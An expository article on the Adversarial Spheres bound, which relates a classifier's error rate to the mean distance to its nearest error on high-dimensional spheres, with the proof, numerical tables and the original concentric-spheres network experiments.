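# Test error and distance to the nearest error in high-dimensional classification: the O(1/√d) bound

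## Error rates, nearest errors and high-dimensional spheres

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong although it lies very close to one that the classifier gets right. The best-known examples are photographs that look unchanged to a person but that a computer misclassifies. In January 2018, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues at Google Brain connected these nearby errors with the classifier's error rate. *Adversarial Spheres* proved that if any kind of classifier mislabels a fixed fraction of a sphere in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest mislabelled point is at most of the order of 1/√d.

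"Dimension" here means the number of coordinates of an input. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The distance between two images is the Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

### Accurate classifiers with errors everywhere

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), ImageNet photographs and images from YouTube, and for every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that looked almost identical to the original. One of their digit networks had a test error of 1.54 percent. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the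 training images to zero. Larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, left its error rate on the same images at 0 percent, so errors lie close to these images but random noise almost never produces one.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called this the adversarial examples paradox: the classes seem well separated because the classifier sorts them accurately, yet every image of one class is very close to an image that the network puts in another.

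Before 2018, most explanations attributed adversarial examples to a fault in the networks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors occupy pockets that have extremely low probability but are dense, "much like the rational numbers", so that a test set hardly ever contains one even though every test image has one nearby. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that networks are too linear. A linear unit computes a weighted sum of its d inputs. If the weights have average size m, shifting every input by a tiny ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmd, which can be large when d is large, even if each shift is invisible. Other researchers held that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin region of pixel space that real images occupy, where a network has had no training. Others blamed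 the architecture, for instance weight matrices with large singular values, which can amplify small changes from layer to layer.

The linear account was the most popular of these and drew the most criticism. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the total for the unperturbed image also grows with d, so the ratio between that total and the change caused by the perturbation stays constant. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier's error stayed at 2.7 percent, and the perturbations needed to fool it were just as visible. They proposed that the boundary between classes extends beyond the region of the data and can lie close alongside the data. Later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear pieces of a network, whereas the linear account requires both to lie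 on the same piece. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) still listed linearity among the most widely accepted reasons, and the cause remains in dispute.

### The error set, its size and its distance

Gilmer and colleagues studied the set of inputs the network gets wrong, called the error set E, rather than the network's internals. They described E with two numbers, the test error and the distance to the nearest error.

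The error rate, μ, is the probability that a random input from the data distribution falls in E. A test on a finite sample only estimates μ. For example, 150 mistakes on 10,000 images give an estimate of about 1.5 percent. A classifier that makes no mistakes on those images probably has a small μ, but it may still be above zero.

The mean distance to the nearest error, D(E), comes from taking a random input x, measuring the ℓ2 distance from x to the closest point of E, and averaging over x:

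D(E) = average over x of the smallest ‖x − y‖ with y in E.

An input that is already an error contributes zero to the average distance. In the sphere theorem, E includes only errors on the sphere itself, so the error rate and the average distance both depend only on points that the data distribution could have produced.

Both also depend on calling a perturbed input an error when the classifier is wrong about that input, a definition the literature does not always use. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by what they compare. Here, h is the classifier, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed one.

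- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the perturbed input.
- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier's answer has changed, rightly or wrongly.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer for the perturbed input differs from the true label of the original.

All three conditions are equivalent if the classifier is right about x and the true label stays the same over the small step from x to x′. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* that this is nearly always so for an accurate image classifier and an invisible perturbation.

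In other settings the definitions can give very different distances. Diochnos and colleagues give an example with strings of random bits. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when 4 particular bits are on, but a classifier has learned to answer "yes" only when those 4 and 96 others are all on. Changing the classifier's answer takes about 50 flips on average, while making it wrong takes only about 2. Switching on whichever of the 4 bits are off makes the correct answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no" (in the rare case that the other 96 are all on, one of them must also be switched off). The prediction-change definition therefore makes this classifier look about 25 times as robust as it is.

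Only the error-region definition ties adversarial examples to test error, because it alone makes them the same set as the classifier's ordinary mistakes. A perfect classifier has an empty error set, so there is no nearest error and the distance is infinite. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier can look fragile, because a small change can move an input across a nearby true class boundary, and the classifier then correctly changes its answer. The sphere theorem gives no limit on the distance when the error rate μ is zero, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are mistaken in describing the result as holding even for an optimal classifier.

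### Red patches on a flat sheet

In two dimensions, the error rate μ puts little constraint on D(E), the average distance to the nearest error. Suppose every point on a square sheet one metre wide is an equally likely input, and errors cover 1 percent of the sheet. If the errors form one square patch in a corner, 10 centimetres wide, the average point is about 64 centimetres from the nearest error. If they form 10,000 square specks, each a millimetre wide and spaced evenly a centimetre apart, the average distance is about 3 millimetres, roughly 200 times smaller.

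Making the errors rarer also has little effect on the distance if they stay in the corner. Shrinking the patch to one centimetre wide, or 0.01 percent of the sheet, raises the mean distance from 64 to about 75 centimetres. When a classifier's errors are clustered, the distance depends mostly on the size of the sheet.

Scattering the errors, on the other hand, can make the distance arbitrarily small. Tanay and Griffin described the extreme case behind the remark about rational numbers, a rule that sorts numbers into positive and negative correctly when they are irrational and wrongly when they are rational. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so μ is zero. The distance is also zero, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number. Such rules exist in every dimension, so a low error rate never guarantees a large distance. High dimension instead limits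 how large the distance can be. A classifier on the sheet can keep its errors far from nearly all points by gathering them in one corner, but no region of a high-dimensional sphere makes this possible.

### Three facts about high-dimensional spheres

If a point is chosen uniformly at random on the sphere of radius 1 around the origin in d dimensions, the squares of its coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry, each square is 1/d on average, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 10,000, that is 0.01.

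*Some limiting distributions of random variables arising from high-dimensional processes* (Bradford, 2021) gives the density of a single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. At height x, the density is proportional to (1 − x²) raised to the power (d − 3)/2. On the ordinary sphere d is 3, so the power is zero and every height between the poles is equally likely. For d = 500 the power is 248.5. The density at height 0.1 is then about 8 percent of its value at height zero, and at height 0.5 it is smaller than at zero by a factor of about 10³¹. As d grows, the distribution approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/d, a limit that *Asymptotic Distribution of Coordinates on High Dimensional Spheres* (Spruill, 2007) describes precisely. The limit is normal because a random point on the sphere can be generated by drawing d independent standard normal numbers and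 dividing each by the length of the resulting vector. In high dimension that length is nearly always close to √d, so each coordinate is close to a normal number divided by √d.

Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator, which is at height zero, halfway between the poles. The band within 0.1 of the equator contains a tenth of the surface of an ordinary sphere but more than 97 percent in 500 dimensions. Since any point of the sphere can serve as the pole, the same holds for every equator. According to lecture slides from UMass, the solid ball behaves in the same way, and the share of its volume farther than ε from a given equator shrinks exponentially in ε²d. The bound on D(E) rests on this fact, because a cap around a pole that covers even a small share of the surface must reach almost to the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

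The third fact is that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart. If we rotate the sphere so that one point is the pole, the height t of the other is a single coordinate, typically about 1/√d in size. The squared distance between the points is 2 − 2t, which is close to 2 when d is large. On a sphere in three dimensions, a quarter of pairs are less than one radius apart, but in 500 dimensions practically none are.

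| Dimension d | Typical size of a coordinate | Share of surface within 0.1 of an equator | Distance between two random points (middle 95% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 10% | 0.32 to 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 68% | 1.27 to 1.55 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 97.5% | 1.35 to 1.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | over 99.99% | 1.40 to 1.43 |

These distances supply a yardstick. An error at distance 0.1 from a point is near, because an unrelated point would be about 1.41 away.

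Random points on the sphere are typically far apart, even though nearly every point is close to any set of reasonable size. Suppose a classifier gets 1 percent of the sphere in 500 dimensions wrong, and random testing finds 10,000 of its mistakes. The closest of these to a fresh point will typically be about 1.3 radii away, hardly nearer than a typical point. The closest point of the whole error set will be only about 0.1 radii away, even if the errors form a single cap. Random sampling therefore gives almost no information about D(E), and an experimenter has to search for the nearest error.

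### Searching for errors and training against them

The standard way to search for a nearby error is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near a correctly classified input and uses the loss, the number that training tries to minimize, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. Each step computes how the loss changes with every coordinate of the input, moves the input a little in a direction that raises the loss, then projects it back into the permitted region. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a small box around the original image as that region. On the sphere, Gilmer and colleagues projected by rescaling the point to its original radius, which keeps the search within the data distribution, and stopped at the first misclassified point to find a near error.

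PGD can miss the nearest error, so it can only overstate a point's distance to that error, and a poor search makes the estimate of D(E) too high. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that the starting point matters little, but it does not rule out an isolated point with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

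Adversarial training applies such a search during training. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the loss half on clean images and half on images perturbed by a single gradient step, which reduced a digit network's error rate on such perturbed images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Mądry and colleagues generalised the method as minimising the highest loss within the permitted region around each input, averaged over the data. They used PGD to approximate that highest loss and trained the network on the perturbed inputs it found. Against their strongest attacks, the trained networks had an accuracy of more than 89 percent on MNIST and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

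### "Tradeoff" and "bound"

On the sphere, a lower test error μ allows a larger average distance to the nearest error, D(E). The first abstract of *Adversarial Spheres* called this a "fundamental tradeoff", which is misleading because a tradeoff normally means giving up some of one good thing to get more of another. A later version of the paper accurately calls it a bound. Each error rate has a greatest possible mean distance, and a classifier that scatters its errors can fall far short of it. Adversarial training is subject to the same limit. It may rearrange the errors so that D(E) comes closer to the maximum, but it can exceed that maximum only by reducing μ.

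Some results in this field do describe a tradeoff between correctness and robustness. Diochnos and colleagues cite a proof that the two can conflict, but it uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which a classifier can lose robustness for answering correctly after the true label has changed.

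## The bound on the sphere, its proof and its numbers

Gilmer and colleagues state the bound as Theorem 5.1 in the later version of their paper, which they retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Take any classifier that is right on a share p of the unit sphere in d dimensions, where p is at least one half but less than one. Let E be the set of points it gets wrong, so that μ = 1 − p. Then

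D(E) ≤ O(Φ⁻¹(p)/√d).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99 percent of standard normal numbers fall below 2.33, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The O means "at most a constant times", with the same constant for every classifier and every dimension. The theorem uses only the size of E and assumes nothing about how the classifier works or was trained.

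The constant is easy to recover. Write α for Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), and φ(z) for the height of the normal bell curve at z, which is e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). In high dimension, the greatest mean distance that any error set of measure μ can have is approximately

[αΦ(α) + φ(α)]/√d.

For small μ this is almost exactly α/√d. The proof first determines the shape of the best error set and then calculates the average distance from a point on the sphere to that set.

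### Caps grow least

For a set A on the sphere, the ε-neighbourhood of A, written A_ε, consists of A and every point within a distance ε of it. The isoperimetric inequality compares the neighbourhoods of different sets. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, in *The Dimension of Almost Spherical Sections of Convex Bodies*, gave the version that the theorem uses in 1977. If A is a closed set on the sphere and B is a spherical cap with the same measure, then

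μ(A_ε) ≥ μ(B_ε) for every ε > 0.

They were studying the nearly round slices that every high-dimensional convex body has. They credit the first general proof of the inequality to E. Schmidt, whose proof was very long. Their shorter proof uses symmetrization, a classical method that reshapes a set to be more like a cap without changing its measure.

The same fact holds on a flat sheet, with a disc in place of the cap. A thin strip of width ε around a region has an area of about ε times the region's perimeter. A disc has the shortest perimeter of all regions with the same area, so the strip adds the least area to a disc.

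Figiel and colleagues measure the distance between two points as the angle between them at the centre of the sphere, while D(E) uses straight-line distance. Points at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line. This length increases with θ all the way to the opposite side of the sphere, so both distances rank points in the same order and the inequality holds for either. The bound also applies to error sets that are not closed, because adding the missing boundary points leaves every point's distance to the set unchanged and can only increase the set's measure.

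### From neighbourhoods to the average distance

Gilmer and colleagues cite this work for the claim that a cap has the greatest mean distance among all sets of its measure. The inequality concerns neighbourhoods, and their proof omits the step from neighbourhoods to mean distance.

The missing step is a general rule about averages. Life expectancy at birth is roughly the share of people who reach their first birthday, plus the share who reach their second, and so on. In the same way, the average of any quantity that is never negative equals the total, over all thresholds ε, of the probability that the quantity exceeds ε. For the distance to the nearest error this gives

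D(E) = ∫ P(distance from x to E > ε) dε = ∫ [1 − μ(E_ε)] dε,

where ε runs from 0 to 2, the diameter of the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap makes μ(E_ε) as small as possible at every ε, so it makes the integrand as large as possible at every ε, and therefore also the integral. It matters that the same shape wins at every distance. If one shape grew least over short distances and another over long ones, the inequality would not settle which has the greater average.

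### How far the average point lies from a cap

We can rotate the sphere so that the cap is centered on the north pole. The cap then consists of all points whose first coordinate, the height x₁, exceeds some value. Each coordinate of a random point is nearly normal with variance 1/d, so a cap of measure μ begins at a height of about α/√d. For μ = 1 percent and d = 500, that height is 2.326/22.36, or 0.104.

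Integrating a power of the cosine, as Figiel and colleagues do, gives the exact height at which the cap starts. At d = 500 this height is 0.104, which matches the normal approximation to three decimal places. In three dimensions the approximation fails, because it starts the cap at height 1.34, outside the sphere, while the true height is 0.98.

A point inside the cap has distance zero. For a point below the cap, the nearest point of the cap is due north, on its edge. The straight-line distance between the two equals their difference in height divided by the cosine of the latitude halfway between them. In high dimension both points are close to the equator, where the cosine is nearly 1, so the distance is almost exactly α/√d − x₁.

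It remains to average this over the sphere. Write x₁ as Z/√d, where Z is approximately a standard normal number. The mean distance is then 1/√d times the average of α − Z over the cases where Z is below α, with zero for the rest:

∫ (α − z)φ(z) dz = αΦ(α) + φ(α),

where z runs from −∞ to α. The first term comes from the constant α, and the second from the fact that −zφ(z) is the derivative of φ(z). At μ = 1 percent the two terms are 2.303 and 0.027, which add up to 2.33. The greatest possible mean distance is therefore about 2.33/√d.

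### Slips in the published version

In the published sketch, Gilmer and colleagues multiply the difference in height by √2 to obtain the distance. The correct factor is one over the cosine of the latitude halfway along the route, which equals √2 only at 45 degrees and is about 1.001 for typical points in 500 dimensions. The theorem still holds, since the O absorbs any constant, but taking the √2 literally would make distances 41 percent too large. They left the √2 out of their plot, where the curve Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d for d = 500 closely matches the average distance from a million random points to actual caps. The sketch also has a sign error, setting α equal to Φ⁻¹(μ), which is negative whenever the classifier is right more than half the time.

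The other problem is in the theorem itself. At an error rate of 50 percent, Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so the stated limit on the mean distance is zero whatever the constant. This cannot be right, because if a classifier misclassifies exactly the northern hemisphere, points in the southern hemisphere are still some distance from the nearest error. The full expression gives 0.4/√d, because αΦ(α) is zero and φ(α) is 0.399. The term that the published form omits shrinks quickly as the error rate falls. At 10 percent the published form gives 1.28/√d and the full one 1.33/√d, and at 1 percent they differ by less than 0.2 percent.

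### Almost every point, as well as the average

An average can conceal large differences between points. In 500 dimensions, if the errors form a cap of measure 1 percent around the north pole, the south pole is 1.49 from the nearest error, more than fourteen times the average of 0.104. Hardly any points are like it. By the isoperimetric inequality, the share of the sphere within ε of an error is at least the share within ε of a cap of the same measure, which is about

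Φ(ε√d − α).

If a classifier gets 1 percent of the sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, at least half the sphere lies within 0.104 of an error and at least 99 percent lies within 0.208. In 3,072 dimensions, the two distances are 0.042 and 0.084.

Papers on adversarial defences usually fix a perturbation size and count the test inputs that have no error within it, rather than reporting D(E). If a classifier has 99 percent accuracy on the sphere in 500 dimensions, at most 50 percent of points can have no error within a distance of 0.104, and at most 1 percent can have none within 0.208.

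*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a related theorem to show that most points lie close to an error. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, the points farther than r from it make up at most 2 exp(−cdr²) of the surface, where c is a positive constant. An accurate classifier's error set is far smaller than half the sphere, so the theorem applies only after the set is widened to include nearby points. For an error set of measure 1 percent, the points within 2.33/√d of it cover at least half the sphere. Applying the theorem to this widened set shows that at most 2 exp(−cdr²) of the surface lies farther than 2.33/√d + r from the error set.

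Figiel and colleagues use a lemma of Paul Lévy to give explicit constants for this kind of concentration. For any continuous function on the sphere, at most a fraction 4 exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere lies at an angle of more than ε from the set where the function equals its median. If the function is height, that set is the equator. In 500 dimensions, at most about 0.02 percent of the sphere lies more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from the equator.

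### The limit in numbers

The table gives the greatest possible mean distance to the nearest error on a sphere of radius 1. The values for two and three dimensions are exact, and the others use the normal approximation. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528.

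| Dimension d | Error rate 50% | Error rate 10% | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.138 |
| 3,072 | 0.0072 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.056 |
| 150,528 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 |

On a circle, if a classifier gets 1 percent of points wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error can be as large as 1.25, almost the same as if it got only one point wrong. In 150,528 dimensions, that average is at most 0.006, about two hundred times smaller.

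Across each row, the limit rises little as the classifier improves. From 500 dimensions upwards, reducing the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises the limit on the mean distance by only a third. Doubling the limit requires reducing the error rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 in a million, a reduction of about six thousand times, and tripling it requires a rate of roughly one in 700 billion. The limit rises this slowly because a cap must start at twice the height for its mean distance to double, and the area of the normal tail beyond α shrinks roughly like e^(−α²/2).

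The same relation gives the highest error rate that allows a chosen mean distance. For the average point on the unit sphere to be 0.1 from the nearest error in 500 dimensions, the error rate must be no more than about 1.3 percent, which many classifiers achieve. In 3,072 dimensions it must be no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about one error in 67 million inputs. In 150,528 dimensions it must be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which no test could tell from zero because nobody could draw enough samples to expect a single error. In general, a fixed mean distance D requires an error rate of roughly e^(−D²d/2) or less, which shrinks exponentially as the dimension d grows.

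### Absolute and relative distance

The bound contains the factor 1/√d because the sphere's radius is fixed at 1. Rescaling the sphere changes the unit of length but not the classifier. Distances grow in proportion to the radius, so on a sphere of radius √d the limit for a 1 percent error rate is 2.33 whenever d is large.

A radius of √d is often more natural than a radius of 1. On the unit sphere, a typical coordinate shrinks like 1/√d as d grows, but a typical pixel does not get darker because an image has more pixels. If each coordinate keeps a typical size of 1, the input has length √d, which is about 22 at d = 500, 55 at d = 3,072 and 388 at d = 150,528. The limit of 2.33 is then about 10, 4 and 0.6 percent of that length. Random vectors with independent standard normal coordinates also have length close to √d, so the Gaussian version of the bound for noisy photographs has no √d in it.

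If the error rate and the size of a typical coordinate stay fixed as the dimension grows, errors get closer relative to the length of the input and to the distance between unrelated inputs, which is about 1.41√d, but not in absolute terms. The change needed in each coordinate also shrinks. A perturbation of length 2.33, spread evenly over all the coordinates, changes each one by 2.33/√d. That is 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528, where a typical coordinate is 1. A perturbation of constant length can therefore become harder to see as the dimension grows.

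Input scaling also affects comparisons between experiments. The limit should fall like 1/√d if researchers divide every input by its length, but stay constant as d grows if they leave pixel values on a fixed scale.

### One large patch or many small ones

An early objection in online discussion of the paper was that it tied test error too closely to adversarial vulnerability, since two classifiers with equal test error could differ greatly in vulnerability. Most inputs are far from any error if a classifier's errors form a few large patches, but close to one if the same total area is split into many tiny patches.

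This is true of the flat sheet, where gathering the scattered specks into one corner patch puts the errors far from the average point. The argument fails in high dimensions because even the best possible patch is no longer far from most points. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1 percent of the surface reaches 11 degrees from the pole, so nearly all points are far from it. A cap with the same share of the surface reaches 84 degrees in 500 dimensions, 87.6 degrees in 3,072 and 89.7 degrees in 150,528. Most points lie in a band around the equator, at 90 degrees, so they are close to the cap's edge.

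No arrangement of the errors gives a larger mean distance than a single cap of the same total size, though some give a smaller one. For a 1 percent error rate in 500 dimensions, a single cap gives a mean distance of 0.104. Splitting the errors into two equal caps at opposite poles reduces it to about 0.080. Splitting them into 100 caps centred on mutually perpendicular axes, each covering 0.01 percent of the sphere, reduces it to about 0.054.

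Dividing the errors into a hundred patches thus halves the distance on this sphere. On the flat sheet, dividing the corner patch into a hundred evenly spaced squares reduces the distance from 64 centimetres to about 3, a factor of roughly 20. The reduction is much smaller on the sphere because a cap with a hundredth of the area is nearly as wide as the original, with its edge at a height of 0.166 instead of 0.104.

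Tiny specks of error work well on the sheet, but on the sphere they leave almost every point far from an error unless there are an enormous number of them. In 500 dimensions, the points within 0.1 of a given speck make up less than 10⁻⁴⁹⁰ of the surface. It would take more than 10⁴⁸⁹ specks to put half the sphere within 0.1 of one, whereas a single cap with 1 percent of the surface nearly does so. One connected region of error with a smooth edge is therefore enough to produce small distances on the sphere, without the dense, scattered pockets of error that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

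### Classifiers at the limit, below it and without errors

Theorem 5.1 gives no lower limit on the mean distance to the nearest error, so a classifier with a 1 percent error rate in 500 dimensions could have a mean distance of 0.104, 0.054 or nearly zero.

Gilmer and colleagues infer from the theorem that, on the sphere, the only way to make adversarial examples less frequent is to reduce the test error. This is true only if the classifier's errors already nearly form a cap. If they form the hundred small caps described above, merging these into one would nearly double the mean distance to the nearest error without changing the 1 percent error rate. The conclusion therefore depends on how close real classifiers come to the limit. The proof cannot establish this, and Gilmer and colleagues later measured it in trained networks.

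The theorem also gives no useful bound for a classifier without errors. As μ approaches zero, α grows without bound, so the permitted distance is no longer small. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes a perfect classifier for the task Gilmer and colleagues gave their networks. In that task, one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The classifier assigns a point to the inner class if it is at most 1.15 from the centre, and otherwise to the outer class. In every dimension, it makes no mistakes, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its answer to any data point, even if the perturbation moves the point off its sphere. High dimension alone therefore does not cause adversarial examples here; the classifier must also have a nonzero error rate, however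 small.

Głuch and Urbanke then arrive at a much stricter limit than Gilmer and colleagues on how robust a classifier can be if its error rate is at least δ. They estimate that widening a cap by ε multiplies its measure by about (1 + ε)^d. On this estimate, a cap covering 1 percent of the sphere in 500 dimensions would cover half of it after widening by 0.008, and the limit on robustness would shrink like 1/d instead of 1/√d.

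The estimate is wrong for a fixed error rate, because the cap has to widen by 0.104. A cap grows at the assumed rate only if its edge is about 45 degrees above the equator, and in 500 dimensions such a cap covers less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of the sphere. A cap of constant measure has its edge near the equator and grows much more slowly, by a factor of roughly e^(εα√d) at first. The order 1/√d is therefore correct for a classifier with a measurable error rate.

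The proof also depends on the data being spread evenly over the sphere, because the isoperimetric inequality compares sets by their share of the surface and D(E) is an average over that surface. On a suitably stretched distribution, a region containing 1 percent of the data can be far from nearly all the rest, as it can on the sheet. Zhao doubts that the result explains practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images are not uniform on a sphere and may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. He adds that a distance such as ℓ2 is not the same as how different two images look to people.

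### Whether adversarial errors are a special class

Gilmer and colleagues also conclude from the isoperimetric argument that there is "nothing 'special' about adversarial examples as a class." They reason that if a model is reasonably accurate, a small perturbation of a typical error will produce a point the model classifies correctly, so most errors are adversarial relative to some correctly classified point, whether a search or an ordinary test found them. They add that there is no hope of finding a characteristic of adversarial examples that reveals tampering.

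To check the first part, exchange the roles of the two sets. Let C be the set of points that the classifier gets right, with measure 1 − μ, and consider the distance from each error to C. The theorem as published does not cover this case, because it assumes that the target set takes up at most half the sphere. Putting the measure of C into its formula would give a negative distance for any classifier that is right more than half the time. The full expression still works. Its average runs over the whole sphere, including the correct points, whose distance to C is zero, so dividing by μ gives the average over the errors alone. An error is therefore, on average, at most about

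[φ(α) − αμ]/(μ√d)

from the nearest correctly classified point. The worst case is again a single cap of errors.

For a 1 percent error rate the limit is 0.34/√d, or 0.015 in 500 dimensions. So an error in the worst-case cap is about seven times closer to a correct point than an average point of the sphere is to an error. Most of a cap's area lies just inside its edge, for the same reason that most of the sphere's area lies near the equator. At least half of the errors are within 0.011 of a correct point, and at least 99 percent are within 0.062.

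The claim holds for every fixed error rate strictly between 0 and 100 percent, so the order 1/√d does not depend on the classifier being reasonably accurate. The endpoints are excluded because there would be either no errors or no correct points. Greater accuracy does strengthen the result by lowering the limit, which is 2.35/√d at an error rate of 99 percent, 0.80/√d at 50 percent, 0.47/√d at 10 percent and 0.34/√d at 1 percent. For small μ the limit is close to 1/(α√d), which keeps falling as μ does.

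The nearby correct point can be any point on the sphere, including one that nobody has sampled. In high dimension the recorded inputs are nearly always far from a given error, so someone who has only the error and the test set could not recognise the error as a small change to a known input.

The second part, about tampering, goes beyond what the geometry supports. The argument shows that closeness to a correctly classified point does not distinguish an error found by search from one found by chance, but other signs of tampering may exist. A search that stops at the first error finds points at the edge of the error set, while random errors spread through the layer behind it. A search that keeps raising the loss can end up deep inside the error set, where random sampling almost never lands. In 500 dimensions, an error at height 0.5 in a cap around the pole would be strong evidence that someone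 had searched for it. To recognise such an error, a defender would need to know where the error set lies, and defenders seldom do.

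## ReLU networks trained on two concentric spheres

The theorem sets an upper limit on the average distance from a point on a sphere to a classifier's nearest error, but trained networks could fall well short of that limit. To measure how close they come, Gilmer and colleagues built a task from two concentric spheres. They knew its data distribution exactly, so they could keep their search for errors inside it.

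### The task and the search for errors

Each input is a point in d dimensions with a random direction and a length of 1 or 1.3, with equal probability. The label is the sphere the point is on. Gilmer and colleagues chose 1.3 arbitrarily and did not study how the gap between the spheres affects the results.

The correct class depends only on the input's Euclidean length. But the network receives the input as d coordinates, so training has to produce a function that behaves like the sum of their squares.

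The search used a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that stays on the sphere. All points on one sphere have the same true label, so any point on it that the network assigns to the other class is an error. Each such point is as likely an input as any other on the sphere, which rules out the explanation that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. A search allowed to leave the sphere could move a point on the inner sphere outwards by 0.15 and reach even the ideal boundary, at a radius where no data occur.

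The search ran for up to 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. To find the worst errors instead of nearby ones, Gilmer and colleagues ran all 1,000 steps, so the search can end far from its starting point.

### No errors in 20 million samples

The first experiment used 500 dimensions and a ReLU network, in which each unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and about 1.5 million weights. It was trained for a million steps on 50 new points per step, for a total of 50 million different points.

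Gilmer and colleagues tested the trained network on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. Its average loss on fresh data was below 10⁻⁹. Yet the search found errors on both spheres. On the inner sphere, their mean distance from a random starting point was 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also drew the network's decision boundary on flat slices through the centre, where the two spheres appear as two circles. On a slice in two random directions, the boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between them. When one of the directions pointed to a worst-case error, the boundary bulged so far that the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 units from the centre to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors at right angles, it misclassified the entire outer circle. A circle has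 no area on a 499-dimensional surface, so the overall error rate could still be too small to measure.

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, point out that this experiment refutes the hypothesis that adversarial examples must lie where data are rare. It shows only that they need not lie there, so in other tasks, including image classification, the errors that a search finds may still lie mostly off the data.

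### Fewer dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10, each time searching for errors from 100 random starting points. Below 100 dimensions, the search stopped finding errors in every network after enough training. At d = 100 it kept finding them, and the mean distance to them levelled off at about 0.7. At d = 500 it levelled off at about 0.18. In two dimensions, 100 training points were enough to train a network without errors.

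The threshold of 100 dimensions is specific to this architecture, amount of data and search. It also changed between versions of the paper. *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (Bekasov and Murray, 2018) cites an earlier version as reporting errors in more than 60 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues note that failing to find errors does not prove that a network has none.

The measured distance fell from 0.7 to 0.18, a factor of 3.9, as the dimension rose from 100 to 500. At a fixed error rate, the upper bound on the mean distance scales as 1/√d and would fall by a factor of only about 2.2. The same 50 million training points probably left a larger error rate in the harder, 500-dimensional task. The search may also have overstated the distance more at d = 100. If 0.7 is the true mean distance there, the bound implies an error rate of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far too small to confirm by sampling.

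### Sixty networks against the limit

The main comparison with the theorem used 500 dimensions and three architectures:

- the ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units
- a ReLU network with eight hidden layers of 2,000 units and about 29 million parameters
- a "quadratic network" with one hidden layer of 1,000 units that square their weighted sums, which has about 500,000 parameters and suits the task because squared coordinates give the length.

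Gilmer and colleagues trained each architecture on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply of new points. They trained four networks from different random initializations for each combination of architecture and training set size, for a total of 60 networks. Several times during training, they measured each network's error rate μ on a million random points and its mean distance to the nearest error D(E) from 100 starting points, this time with a finer step of 0.001. They plotted the results for the inner sphere beside the theoretical limit for each error rate.

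The points lay close to the limit for all three architectures. According to the abstract of the 2018 workshop version, all the error sets "naturally approach this theoretical bound". Gilmer and colleagues were surprised that an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters behaved so much like the simpler quadratic one, and took this as evidence that the decision boundaries have a similar geometry.

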